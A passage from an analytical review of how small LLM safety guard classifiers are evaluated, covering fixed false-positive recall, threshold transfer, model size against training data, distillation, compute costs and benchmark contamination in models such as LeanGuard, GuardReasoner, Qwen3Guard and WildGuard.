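Comparing two classifiers at the same false-alarm rate is fairer, because the result doesn't depend on their default thresholds. For each one, the tester raises the threshold until the classifier flags at most, say, 1% of the harmless items, and then measures recall.

Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate can separate models that look almost identical by other measures. LeanGuard's headline average is 82.90 and GuardReasoner 1B's is 82.05. But at a 1% false-positive rate, Na found that LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. LeanGuard, the smaller model, is much better by this measure, but neither result is impressive. If one item in a thousand were harmful, about 4% of the items LeanGuard flagged would be harmful, compared with about 1% for GuardReasoner.

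Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, had already found the same pattern. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier on GuardReasoner's training data and ran it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy. At the default threshold, the reasoning version had a recall of 76.9% but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless items. When they limited false positives to 1%, its recall fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for the version without reasoning.

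The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the model writes its reasoning, its estimated probability of harm moves towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the estimate rose from 9% to 99%. Raising the threshold enough to remove such errors also removes correct verdicts with similar scores. On the HarmBench responses, the reasoning version caught 89% of harmful items at the default threshold and none at a 1% false-positive rate. That set has only about 326 harmless responses, so the 1% limit allows three false alarms, and four confident mistakes can force the threshold too high to catch any harmful items.

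To apply this method to a reasoning model, the tester has to choose how to extract a graded score, because the model writes text and doesn't produce a score directly as an encoder does. Na used the probability of the word "harmful" at the point where GuardReasoner gives its verdict. Rescaling those probabilities wouldn't change the result, since recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the items. But a different extraction method could change the ranking. Na lists this choice among the study's limitations, claiming only that the encoder has substantially higher recall and not giving the gap an exact size.

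Chegini and colleagues show how much the choice of score can matter. They tested QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, with two scores: the probability of its verdict word, and the confidence rating from 0 to 100 in its answer.

| Recall of QwQ-32B at a 1% false-positive rate | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

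Whether reasoning helps depends on the scoring method, since it hurts under the first and helps under stated confidence. Stated confidence gave worse results on average, so Na's choice of the first method wasn't obviously unfair to GuardReasoner. But on the OpenAI Moderation set, switching to stated confidence raised the reasoning model's recall from 6.7% to 29.0%. Two studies found that LeanGuard has an advantage at strict settings, so the advantage is probably real. But both used GuardReasoner's training data, and the result may not hold for reasoning guards trained differently.

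Measures that cover all thresholds can also hide what happens at strict ones. ROC AUC, for example, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, another detector of attacks on chatbots, compares it with its predecessor of the same size on a private English test. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%, but AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. AUC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so recall at rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it.

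Some classifiers can't be compared this way. Kang and colleagues decided against measures that need graded scores because several commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, return only a verdict. A tester can report such a service's recall and false-positive rate at the setting it provides, then set the other classifiers to the same false-positive rate.

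The 1% false-positive rate is also a convention, and it allows many false alarms on a busy service. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Anthropic's figure for its screening system, which refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 20 times as many false alarms on the same traffic.

### Thresholds that don't transfer

In these comparisons, the tester can choose the threshold using the test labels. An operator has to choose one in advance, using whatever labelled data is available, and hope that new traffic resembles that data.

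NeuralTrust set its detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of the harmless prompts in its validation data. The detector had an F1 of 99.1% on the company's own test set. NeuralTrust then ran it at the same threshold on nine outside benchmarks, five of which contain harmless prompts.

| Outside benchmark | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| S-Labs Prompt Injection | 9.4% | 84.8% |
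| xTRam1 Safe Guard | 20.9% | 74.7% |
| NotInject (harmless prompts only) | 33.9% | Not meaningful |
| Rogue Security | 36.9% | 67.2% |
| SPML Chatbot Prompt Injection | 83.4% | 87.2% |

None of the five comes close to the 1% target. If harmless texts from a new source tend to score higher, more of them exceed the threshold. The card says the target applies only to data like the validation set, and recommends setting the threshold again on representative traffic.

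Setting the threshold to maximise F1 can cause a similar problem. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.9 on a benchmark should flag anything with a probability of harm above 0.45. On traffic where harm is rare and the best possible F1 is 0.3, it should flag anything above 0.15. Because the best threshold depends on the other items in the batch, there is no particular reason to expect one tuned on a benchmark to be right for a product.

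Among NeuralTrust's five benchmarks that include harmless prompts, the model has its highest F1 (87.2%) on SPML, where it wrongly flags 83.4% of the harmless prompts. The accuracy, recall and false-positive rate on the model card imply that about 78% of SPML items are attacks. With that many attacks, flagging every item would give an F1 of about 87.9%, slightly higher than the model's.

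## How much do model size and training data each contribute?

Even with a fair scoring method, comparing two makers' classifiers can't show how much size contributed to either score, because the classifiers also differ in training data, label policies and starting models. Researchers have to train the same kind of model at several sizes on the same examples to isolate the effect of size, and train the same model on different sets of examples to isolate the effect of the data.

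### Charts of size against score

Some papers plot scores against size for models from many makers and draw a conclusion from the trend. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, the 2026 workshop paper that ranks 14 guards by recall, reports a correlation of 0.21 between recall and the logarithm of model size (p = 0.48). It calls this correlation negligible and "inverse", although 0.21 is positive. It concludes that larger models are not safer.

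The estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 14 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so larger models might tend to catch somewhat less harm or a good deal more.

The answer also depends on which measure and which models are used. The paper's appendix gives each model's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between a classifier's verdicts and the true labels. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and one that flags everything scores 0. The correlations below are calculated from the paper's published sizes and scores.

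| Models included | Size and recall | Size and MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| The 11 decoders | −0.23 | −0.24 |

The 0.67 comes almost entirely from three encoders, which are the smallest models in the study and have low MCCs. But these encoders were also built for other tasks. PoliteGuard judges politeness. MetaHateBERT detects hate speech and catches only 4% of the violent items. EthicalEye detects toxic language and catches 92% of the profanity, more than any other model, but only 19% of the violence. Making these encoders larger would not have taught them to recognize dangerous advice.

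Without the encoders, both correlations turn negative, mainly because the two largest models, Llama Guard 4 (12B) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), flag few items on this test. A developer can make a model flag more or less without changing its size. Qwen's 4B guard ranks first for recall because the benchmark counts its "controversial" verdicts as harmful, and it would rank tenth if they counted as harmless. The paper also gives two sizes for DynaGuard, 8B in the list of models and 4B in the appendix.

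Two papers draw opposite conclusions about scale. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a 0.3B guard, plots average F1 against size for models from several makers and concludes that data quality, training strategy and specialisation matter more than scale. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a 14B guard, reports that performance correlates strongly with scale, especially across languages and against attempts to manipulate the classifier. Each conclusion favours the model its paper presents. Either could be right, but a chart of unrelated models can't show which one is.

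### LeanGuard and a shared training set

Na trained LeanGuard on the same examples as the larger models it is compared with, which removes one of the main differences between them. The examples come from *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which combined four public moderation datasets and used GPT-4o to write an explanation for each label. The public version has 127,465 examples. GuardReasoner was trained to produce the explanation and then the verdict, while LeanGuard was trained to produce only the verdict.

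LeanGuard starts from ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. It processes the prompt and any response in a single pass and condenses them into one list of numbers. Three small output layers use that list to predict whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Na trained the model for one pass over the data, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds to see how much the result varied.

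| Model | Parameters | Average F1 | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 395M | 82.90 | Na |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 1.24B | 82.05 | Na |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 3B | 82.50 | Liu and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 8B | 84.09 | Liu and colleagues |

LeanGuard's score is the mean of the three runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.26. Its lead over the 1B model is about three times that, but its lead over the 3B model is only 0.4 points. The smaller lead could partly reflect differences in scoring, because Na copied the 3B model's score from the GuardReasoner paper, and Na's score for the 1B model is 0.3 points higher than that paper's (82.05 and 81.75).

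Na's comparison stops at 3B parameters. The 8B GuardReasoner, trained on the same corpus, scores about 1.2 points higher than LeanGuard. The result therefore supports the claim that a 395M encoder can match reasoning guards three to eight times its size on these tests, but it doesn't rule out gains from larger models.

The models also differ in ways other than size, even with a shared training set. Na notes that ModernBERT's pretraining (general training on text before any moderation training) is newer than that of the Llama models behind GuardReasoner. Na therefore claims only that a small encoder is sufficient, and doesn't credit the encoder design for the lead.

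A closer comparison is between LeanGuard and a Llama 1B model that Na trained on the labels alone. That model scored 81.42, or 81.35 when it also learned the explanations. LeanGuard is still 1.5 points ahead of a decoder three times its size, and the explanations don't account for the gap. But Na updated all of LeanGuard's weights and only a small set of added weights in the larger decoders.

The training procedure can matter more than size. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 1B on labels alone, using nearly the same data from the same four sources, but their version scored 74.7, almost seven points below Na's. The table shows how their results changed with size.

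| Training by Liu and colleagues | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Explanations and labels | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |

Larger guards score worse in the first row, but a large part of the 8B model's deficit is in refusal detection, where it scores 56.6 when trained with labels only and 89.6 with explanations. Na's much better result at 1B suggests that something was wrong with the label-only training, and that the first row is weak evidence about the effect of size.

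### What size adds within a family

The clearest evidence about the effect of size comes from classifiers released in several sizes. Qwen trained the 0.6B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard with the same label policy and the same kind of starting model. The averages below all use strict mode, so no version benefits from switching modes between tests.

| Test, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | Gain from 0.6B to 8B |
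|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (7 sets) | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 1.5 |
| English responses (7 sets) | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| Chinese prompts (3 sets) | 78.0 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 3.6 |
| Chinese responses (4 sets) | 84.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 1.0 |
| RTP-LX prompts (40 languages) | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 10.2 |
| PolyGuard responses (17 languages) | 73.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 3.3 |

On English prompts, a model with 13 times as many parameters scores 1.5 points higher. Most claims about small classifiers rely on English tests like these, where size makes little difference. The 4B model's average is slightly uncertain because two of Qwen's tables give it different scores on WildGuardTest. Using the higher score would raise its average to 86.0.

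The gain is much larger on RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts in many languages. The 8B model still leads the 0.6B model by only 1.9 points in English (92.1 to 90.2), but it leads by 12.7 in Arabic, 9.1 in Korean, and an average of 11.7 in the 30 languages that Qwen groups as "others". A company might lose little by choosing the small model if all its users speak English, but it would lose a good deal if many of them write in Arabic or Korean.

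A likely reason is that a larger language model has learned more about these languages before moderation training. The amount of moderation data in a language doesn't explain the pattern well. The small model is further behind in Korean than in Japanese, even though Korean makes up about 10% of Qwen's training data and Japanese about 5%. Size also doesn't help equally on every multilingual task. The gain is much smaller on the multilingual response test, where the 4B model scores slightly higher than the 8B one.

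Size also seems to matter when guards classify unfamiliar kinds of text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on prompts, on the reasoning that a chatbot writes before it answers, and on the final answers. The benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three large language models labelled each item by majority vote. Five families of guards appear in more than one size, and the table gives F1 for the smallest and largest of each.

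| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B, 8B | 48.4, 73.1 | 52.9, 63.1 | 51.0, 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B | 49.4, 60.5 | 53.9, 59.0 | 50.4, 57.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 8B | 85.5, 88.4 | 71.8, 75.7 | 81.5, 83.6 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B, 8B | 83.5, 91.2 | 65.9, 82.6 | 68.7, 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B, 8B | 88.2, 88.3 | 76.6, 84.3 | 81.7, 86.1 |

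The larger model scores higher in all 15 comparisons, by anywhere from almost nothing to 25 points. Differences between makers are often bigger. For example, the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard beats the 12B Llama Guard 4 by 22 points on prompts and 26 on reasoning. A chart that mixes makers can therefore show no benefit from size even if every maker's larger model is better than its smaller one.

A small model can match a large one on familiar material and still do worse on harder material, so testing only on prompts can mislead. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that its two versions tie on prompts, but the 8B version leads by almost eight points on reasoning. Results also vary between prompt tests. In one table, the two versions score 85.0 and 85.8 on one test and 76.6 and 82.1 on another.

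Size may matter differently for general models without moderation training. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) compares Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B on mental-health-related and other emotional safety labels. Performance generally improved with size, with some exceptions. In one category, for example, the 3B model beat the 8B one. Including a few labelled examples in the instruction helped models of every size, even in categories where they had done badly without any.

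### How many examples?

Training sets for guard models have grown quickly. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on about 10,500 labelled examples, after setting aside a quarter of their 13,997 for testing. WildGuard was trained on 86,759 examples, and Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million.

| Classifier | Year | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7B | About 10,500 |
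| WildGuard | 2024 | 7B | 86,759 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6B to 8B | Over 1.19 million |

Llama Guard and WildGuard are the same size, but Liu and colleagues report averages of 64.9 and 78.0 for them across six prompt sets, weighted by the size of each set. Qwen3Guard 0.6B comes within about a point of WildGuard on English prompts, with a twelfth of the parameters and 14 times as many training examples. The three classifiers also started from successive generations of language models (Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen3), and their makers defined harm differently, so these scores alone don't show that more data can replace parameters.

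The 1.19 million figure also overstates Qwen's advantage on English tests. About 22% of the data is English, or roughly 260,000 examples, three times WildGuard's total. Qwen translated its original content into 15 other languages, so some of the examples are translations of others.

Na's experiment with LeanGuard avoids these problems because it varies only the amount of data. Trained on a quarter of the corpus, or about 32,000 examples, LeanGuard scored 81.43. The other 96,000 examples added about 1.5 points. Scores rose steeply at first and then flattened, so more examples of the same kind would probably add little.

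New kinds of examples can help more. Liu and colleagues report GuardReasoner's prompt scores at three model sizes for four training sets. The number of samples in each of the three smaller sets equals the full total minus one of the four sources, so the experiment shows what individual sources contribute, though the paper presents the results as the effect of adding more samples.

| Training data | Examples | 1B | 3B | 8B |
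|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except BeaverTails | 100,358 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| All except Aegis | 116,746 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| All except ToxicChat | 124,743 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| All four sources | 127,544 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

Leaving out BeaverTails, a fifth of the examples, lowers every model's score by 2.3 to 2.5 points. Leaving out any other source lowers it by less than one point. Going from 1B to 8B with all the data adds 1.8 points, and the 1B model with BeaverTails beats the 8B model without it. BeaverTails is also the largest of the three sources that Liu and colleagues removed, so the drop could come from having fewer examples or from losing something distinctive in that dataset. Na's flat curve makes the second explanation more likely, at least if the quarter of the data that Na used contained all four sources.

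The effect is even larger when the new examples match the task. *ReasoningShield* (2025) started from the same Llama 1B and 3B models as GuardReasoner and trained them to detect harm in chatbots' written reasoning. It compared the two families of guards on four sets of reasoning traces.

| Average F1 on reasoning traces | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 78.7 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| ReasoningShield | 87.5 | 89.6 | None reported |

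Training on reasoning traces adds about nine points at each size, while making GuardReasoner eight times larger adds two. ReasoningShield uses a test that suits its own training data, so the nine-point gain doesn't measure data quality in general. But it does show that a larger model can't easily make up for missing training examples.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, found something similar without changing the model's size. They trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B further on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a conversation or the log of an AI agent using tools. Average F1 rose by 45 points on three tests with formats or rules that the original model handled badly, and fell by about a third of a point on ordinary prompts and responses. The original model already contained much of the relevant knowledge, and a small amount of suitable data was enough to make it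 usable on agent logs and written policies.

### A few hundred expert labels

Careful selection can reduce how much training data is needed, though not necessarily for the smallest models. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes experiments at Google on detecting adverts that break the company's rules. The usual approach was to train on about 100,000 crowdworker labels, about 95% of which marked the advert as harmless.

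In their alternative, a general model first labels a large collection of adverts by following a written instruction. A program groups similar adverts within each label and looks for overlaps between the "harmless" and "violating" groups. It picks pairs of adverts from these overlaps that are very similar but have different labels, since the model is probably unreliable on at least one of them. Experts label those pairs. Some of the expert labels go into training and the rest into testing, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

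Krause and Chang tested two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Agreement with experts | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3.25B, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 1.8B, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
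| 3.25B, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The 3.25B model improved by 55% to 65% with a few hundred examples. The 1.8B model didn't improve, but it did as well as before with a tiny fraction of the labels, which would still save money. These results suggest that size and data can't always substitute for each other. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to learn from subtle examples, so better labels may not help.

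This is only one pair of models, so it doesn't establish 2 or 3 billion parameters as a general minimum. LeanGuard learned its task well with 395 million, but it had far more training examples, and Google deliberately selected difficult examples.

The experiment also changed several things at once, so the gain can't be credited to expert accuracy alone. The expert labels were more accurate, but the expert-labelled adverts were also harder to classify, and about 40% of them broke the rules, compared with 5% in the crowdsourced data. Even the best result, 0.56, was well below the experts' agreement with one another (0.81 on that task).

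The title's 10,000-fold reduction in training data refers to larger models in Google's production systems. In the experiments with published scores, the reduction was between about 200-fold and 400-fold. Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones only when the experts agreed with one another at a kappa above 0.8, which limits the method to rules that experts can apply consistently.

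### Distillation

Small classifiers are often trained on labels from much larger models. This is called distillation, and it is one reason a 0.6B classifier can score so well.

Qwen used large models at several stages to build its training data. Language models wrote many of the prompts, starting from examples of each category of harm. A version of Qwen2.5-72B without safety training wrote harmful responses that a normal chatbot would have refused to produce. Several large Qwen models, including ones with 72 billion and 235 billion parameters, voted on the labels for data that humans had not labelled. The combined vote had an F1 above 0.9 on a set of human-labelled examples.

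Next, Qwen tried to correct mistakes in the labels. It split the data in half, trained models on one half and used them to relabel the other, then swapped the halves. No model relabelled the examples it was trained on, so it couldn't repeat wrong labels it had memorised from them. Qwen3-32B was the teacher in the last round of corrections.

In strict mode, that last round raised the 4B model's average by only 0.47 points on prompts and 0.50 on responses. Nearly all the gain on prompts came from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six sets cancelled out. Qwen didn't publish a version trained without any labels from large models, so we can't tell how much the earlier stages contributed.

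Distillation works because copying a large model's judgements can take less knowledge than making them. A large model may need broad knowledge to recognise that an innocent-sounding chemistry question is part of a recipe for a poison. Once the large model has labelled thousands of such questions, a small model can learn which wording and topics tend to go with the "harmful" label.

The small model may learn a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar text. It also inherits the teacher's consistent mistakes, because the training labels don't mark them as wrong.

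A student model can beat the model that helped train it. GuardReasoner 8B averages 84.1, while GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations it was trained on, averages 78.6 when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o was given the correct label for each example before it wrote the explanation, so GuardReasoner learned its verdicts from the original datasets more than from GPT-4o's own classifications of what was harmful.

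Qwen3Guard 0.6B shows that a 0.6B model can apply a moderation policy to English prompts about as well as some 7B models. But Qwen relied on large models to prepare the training data, a form of distillation, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have built such a classifier without large models.

### What a "small" model costs

Parameter count is a poor guide even to how fast a model runs. Liu and colleagues measured the average time per query on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

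| Model | Output tokens per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, verdict only | 19 | 8.4 ms |
| 8B, verdict only | 17 | 13.9 ms |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 254 | 26.6 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 260 | 35.8 ms |

The 1B model that writes out its reasoning takes almost twice as long as the 8B model that doesn't. Among the reasoning models, the 8B version takes only 35% longer than the 1B version, although it has about seven times as many parameters.

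Na's claim that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than GuardReasoner 1B is probably too high. The estimate counts a full pass over the input for every token GuardReasoner generates, but decoders usually store their earlier calculations and process only the new token. For a 200-token input and 254 tokens of output, the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token puts GuardReasoner's computation at about seven times LeanGuard's. The difference in response time could be much larger, because GuardReasoner has to generate its tokens one after another.

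The advertised size may not be a parameter count. *OpenGuardrails* describes reducing a 14B guard "to 3.3B" by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits but doesn't remove any, so the classifier still has 14B parameters. The 3.3B figure equals 14B divided by 4.2, the factor by which memory use fell, and seems to express the model's memory needs as if they were a number of parameters.

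Training the small model can take little compute. GuardReasoner 1B took about 10 hours of H100 time, and the 8B version took about 31. But these figures don't include the compute used by GPT-4o to generate more than 460,000 reasoning steps for the training data. Similarly, UniGuard was trained on 1,000 cases, but it started from a model that Qwen had already trained on 1.19 million examples.

Labelling Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples could have taken as much arithmetic as about 44 million verdicts by the 0.6B classifier. This rough estimate assumes that the 235B model labelled every example once. That model uses 22 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 37 times as much arithmetic as the classifier to read the same text. A service that checks a million messages a day would take about six weeks to produce 44 million verdicts. The true total is uncertain because humans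 labelled some examples and several models voted on others.

Even so, distillation would soon save computation overall on a busy service. Running the 235B model directly on every message would use as much arithmetic as the labelling in little more than a day. Someone who downloads Qwen3Guard doesn't have to do the labelling, and can reasonably compare only the running costs. A company that wants its own classifier also has to count the labelling, the training and any human checking.

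The company also has to count the computation for labeling again whenever its label policy changes. If the service with a million messages a day had to relabel 1.19 million examples every month, it would use more computation on labeling than on classifying messages. That would still be far less than it would need to run the 235B model on all its traffic, but a general model could apply the new policy as soon as someone rewrote its instructions.

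## What is gained by training on data like the test?

A small classifier with suitable training data can beat a larger one without it. But the data may resemble the test more than it resembles the messages a product receives, and then the test score overstates how well the classifier would work in the product.

Training data can resemble a test set to different degrees. It may contain the test items themselves, either copied exactly or put into other words or another language. This is contamination, because the model was trained on the question and usually an answer. The training data may instead contain no test items, only others that the same people or programs produced in the same way. The test is then in-distribution, which is legitimate. Researchers routinely split a dataset into training and test parts to measure how well a model learned that kind of data. The result is harder to interpret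 when they compare the model with one trained on something else, because only one of the two was trained on this kind of text.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. It groups paraphrases and translations with exact copies, since keeping the test set private would prevent all of them. Privacy wouldn't prevent what the paper calls distributional contamination, where the test items are new but follow a pattern common in the training data. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13B model to GPT-4's level, and the usual search for shared word sequences misses such items.

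### WildGuard on its own test

WildGuardTest is an in-distribution test for WildGuard. Language models wrote harmful and harmless requests, and a method called WildTeaming rewrote some of them in the style of jailbreaks, using tactics collected from real users. Several chatbots then wrote replies. Rao and colleagues set aside some of these prompt–response pairs for WildGuardTest and used other items from the same process in WildGuardTrain.

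The WildGuard paper also reports experiments that retrained the model, leaving out one kind of training data each time. Two of these experiments show how much a model gains from examples that resemble the test.

| Data left out of training | F1 on WildGuardTest, jailbreak-style prompts | Average F1, five public prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| Synthetic jailbreak-style prompts | 77.1 | 84.6 |
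| Real users' prompts | 84.6 | 83.9 |

GPT-4 scores 81.6 on the jailbreak-style prompts in WildGuardTest. WildGuard scores 3.9 points higher than that when it has trained on prompts from the same process, and 4.5 points lower when it hasn't. Those prompts make up almost half of the training examples, so part of the drop could come from having less data. But WildGuard's average on the public sets fell by only 1.5 points.

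Only 1,888 prompts in the training data, about 2%, came from real users. Leaving them out lowered the classifier's score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which also consists of real users' prompts. Some of the training prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations from the same organisation that released ToxicChat.

WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on the public prompt sets also depends on training data related to the tests. Its training data included prompts from the same collections as the first Aegis training set. WildGuard beats GPT-4 by 5.0 points on the Aegis test and by 2.5 on ToxicChat. On the other three sets, both models average 90.2. WildGuard's overall lead of 1.5 points therefore comes entirely from the two tests that most resemble its training data. The tie on the other three still supports the claim of a match, but only weakly, because two of those sets contain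 only harmful prompts.

### How large is the advantage?

The best way to measure the in-distribution advantage is to train the same model separately on several datasets and test each version on all of them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) does this with LEG, an encoder that classifies a prompt and marks the words that explain its verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) does the same with LR-Guard, an 8B decoder that learned from a reasoning guard but doesn't write out its own reasoning.

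The table gives F1 for the largest LEG and for LR-Guard, averaged over three training runs. Bold marks the in-distribution scores. WildGuardMix combines WildGuardTrain and WildGuardTest. The models were trained on WildGuardTrain but not on WildGuardTest.

| Model | Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, 304M | Aegis 2.0 | **87.54** | 79.04 | 69.98 |
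| LEG, 304M | WildGuardMix | 81.59 | **87.74** | 61.67 |
| LEG, 304M | ToxicChat | 78.03 | 67.52 | **78.58** |
| LR-Guard, 8B | Aegis 2.0 | **88.00** | 82.91 | 70.38 |
| LR-Guard, 8B | WildGuardMix | 82.28 | **88.87** | 69.25 |
| LR-Guard, 8B | ToxicChat | 79.36 | 73.80 | **83.69** |

On every test, the version trained on the matching dataset scores 5.7 to 13.3 points higher than the next best version of the same model. By comparison, increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6B to 8B parameters raised its average on English prompts by 1.5 points.

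The text of the LEG paper gives a score of 82.07 on Aegis 2.0 for the large version trained on WildGuardMix, but the paper's table lists that score for the 86M version and 81.59 for the large one. The error reverses the comparison with WildGuard, a 7B model trained on the same data, which scores 81.90 and so is slightly ahead of the large LEG.

The advantage probably comes partly from learning where a dataset's annotators drew the line between harmful and harmless, and partly from familiarity with its texts. The amount of training data doesn't explain it. ToxicChat's training half has about 5,000 prompts and WildGuardTrain has almost 87,000 examples, yet the LEG trained on ToxicChat scores 17 points higher on the ToxicChat test than the one trained on WildGuardMix. LEG's design doesn't explain it either. Islam and Surdeanu also trained an ordinary encoder of the same size to give only a verdict,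 and its scores on Aegis 2.0 were almost the same as LEG's (87.37 after training on Aegis 2.0 and 81.45 after training on WildGuardMix).

An advantage this large can decide whether a small model beats a large one. On the Aegis 2.0 test, the 304M LEG trained on Aegis 2.0 beats the 8B LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix by 5.3 points. With the training sets swapped, LR-Guard wins by 6.4 points. When both are trained on the same dataset, LR-Guard is ahead by less than a point.

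The result is even more extreme for the smallest LEG, listed at 22M parameters. After training on Aegis 2.0, it scores 84.18 on the Aegis 2.0 test, above WildGuard's 81.90. On WildGuardTest, it scores 69.72, while WildGuard scores 88.9. Someone who reported only the Aegis 2.0 test could claim that a 22M encoder beats a 7B model.

In-distribution tests may also understate the benefit of a larger model. LR-Guard's lead over LEG averages 2.2 points on the in-distribution tests and 3.4 on the others. An 8B NVIDIA guard trained on Aegis 2.0 scores slightly lower than LEG on the Aegis 2.0 test (86.8 to 87.5) but higher on WildGuardTest (82.1 to 79.0). This evidence is limited, because the models differ in design as well as size, and the large LEG and WildGuard score almost the same on Aegis 2.0 when both are trained on WildGuardMix.

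Islam and colleagues mark GuardReasoner's scores as in-distribution on all three tests because its training data drew on Aegis, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. LeanGuard uses the same training data, which gives it no advantage over GuardReasoner but gives both models an advantage over a guard trained on other data.

A stricter method is to leave one whole dataset out of training and test on it. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fomin (2026) that did this with classifiers of malicious prompts. Ordinary splits gave an AUC up to 8.4 points higher than this method did.

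### Searching the training data for test items

Developers can search their training data for copies of test items. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a detailed audit of this kind in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, covering their own 0.6B guard trained on Russian and English. They compared the test items with 736,803 training texts. An item counted as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or if a large enough share of its short word sequences appeared in one. To check the method, they planted test items in the data. Whole copies received the maximum overlap score of 1, and copies with a fifth of the text missing still scored at least 0.7.

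| Test set | Overlapping items | Change in score after removing overlapping items |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | 27.1% | Recall changes by less than 0.1 points |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 falls from 82.3 to 80.9 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall falls from 80.6% to 78.4% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by up to 1.7 points |

The ToxicChat percentage covers the full dataset of 10,166 prompts, not only the half used for testing. The Aegis 2.0 figure is surprisingly high, given that Oblakov and colleagues had tried to remove its test items from the training data. The largest stage of that clean-up removed only exact copies of at least 40 characters, because a stricter rule would have deleted too many of the harmless Russian examples they had paired with harmful ones.

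On Aegis 2.0, the copies don't seem to have helped much. Removing the 199 test prompts that exactly matched training prompts left F1 unchanged at 82.3, possibly because the training copies have labels from other datasets, which may disagree with the Aegis labels. The guard also scores lower on these prompts than most of the 14 others in the same comparison, so its result is not suspiciously good.

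Rescoring shows whether the model does better on the copied items than on the rest, but the remaining items may also resemble the training data. To find out how much the model gained overall, Oblakov and colleagues would have to retrain it without the related data.

The audit can't detect translations. The English prompt-injection test has the same items as the Russian one, in translation, but the search found only 0.07% overlap. Oblakov and colleagues therefore don't treat the English test as independent. The guard's recall is 99.9% in Russian and 88% in English. Contamination could explain some of that difference, but so could the training data, which is about 60% Russian.

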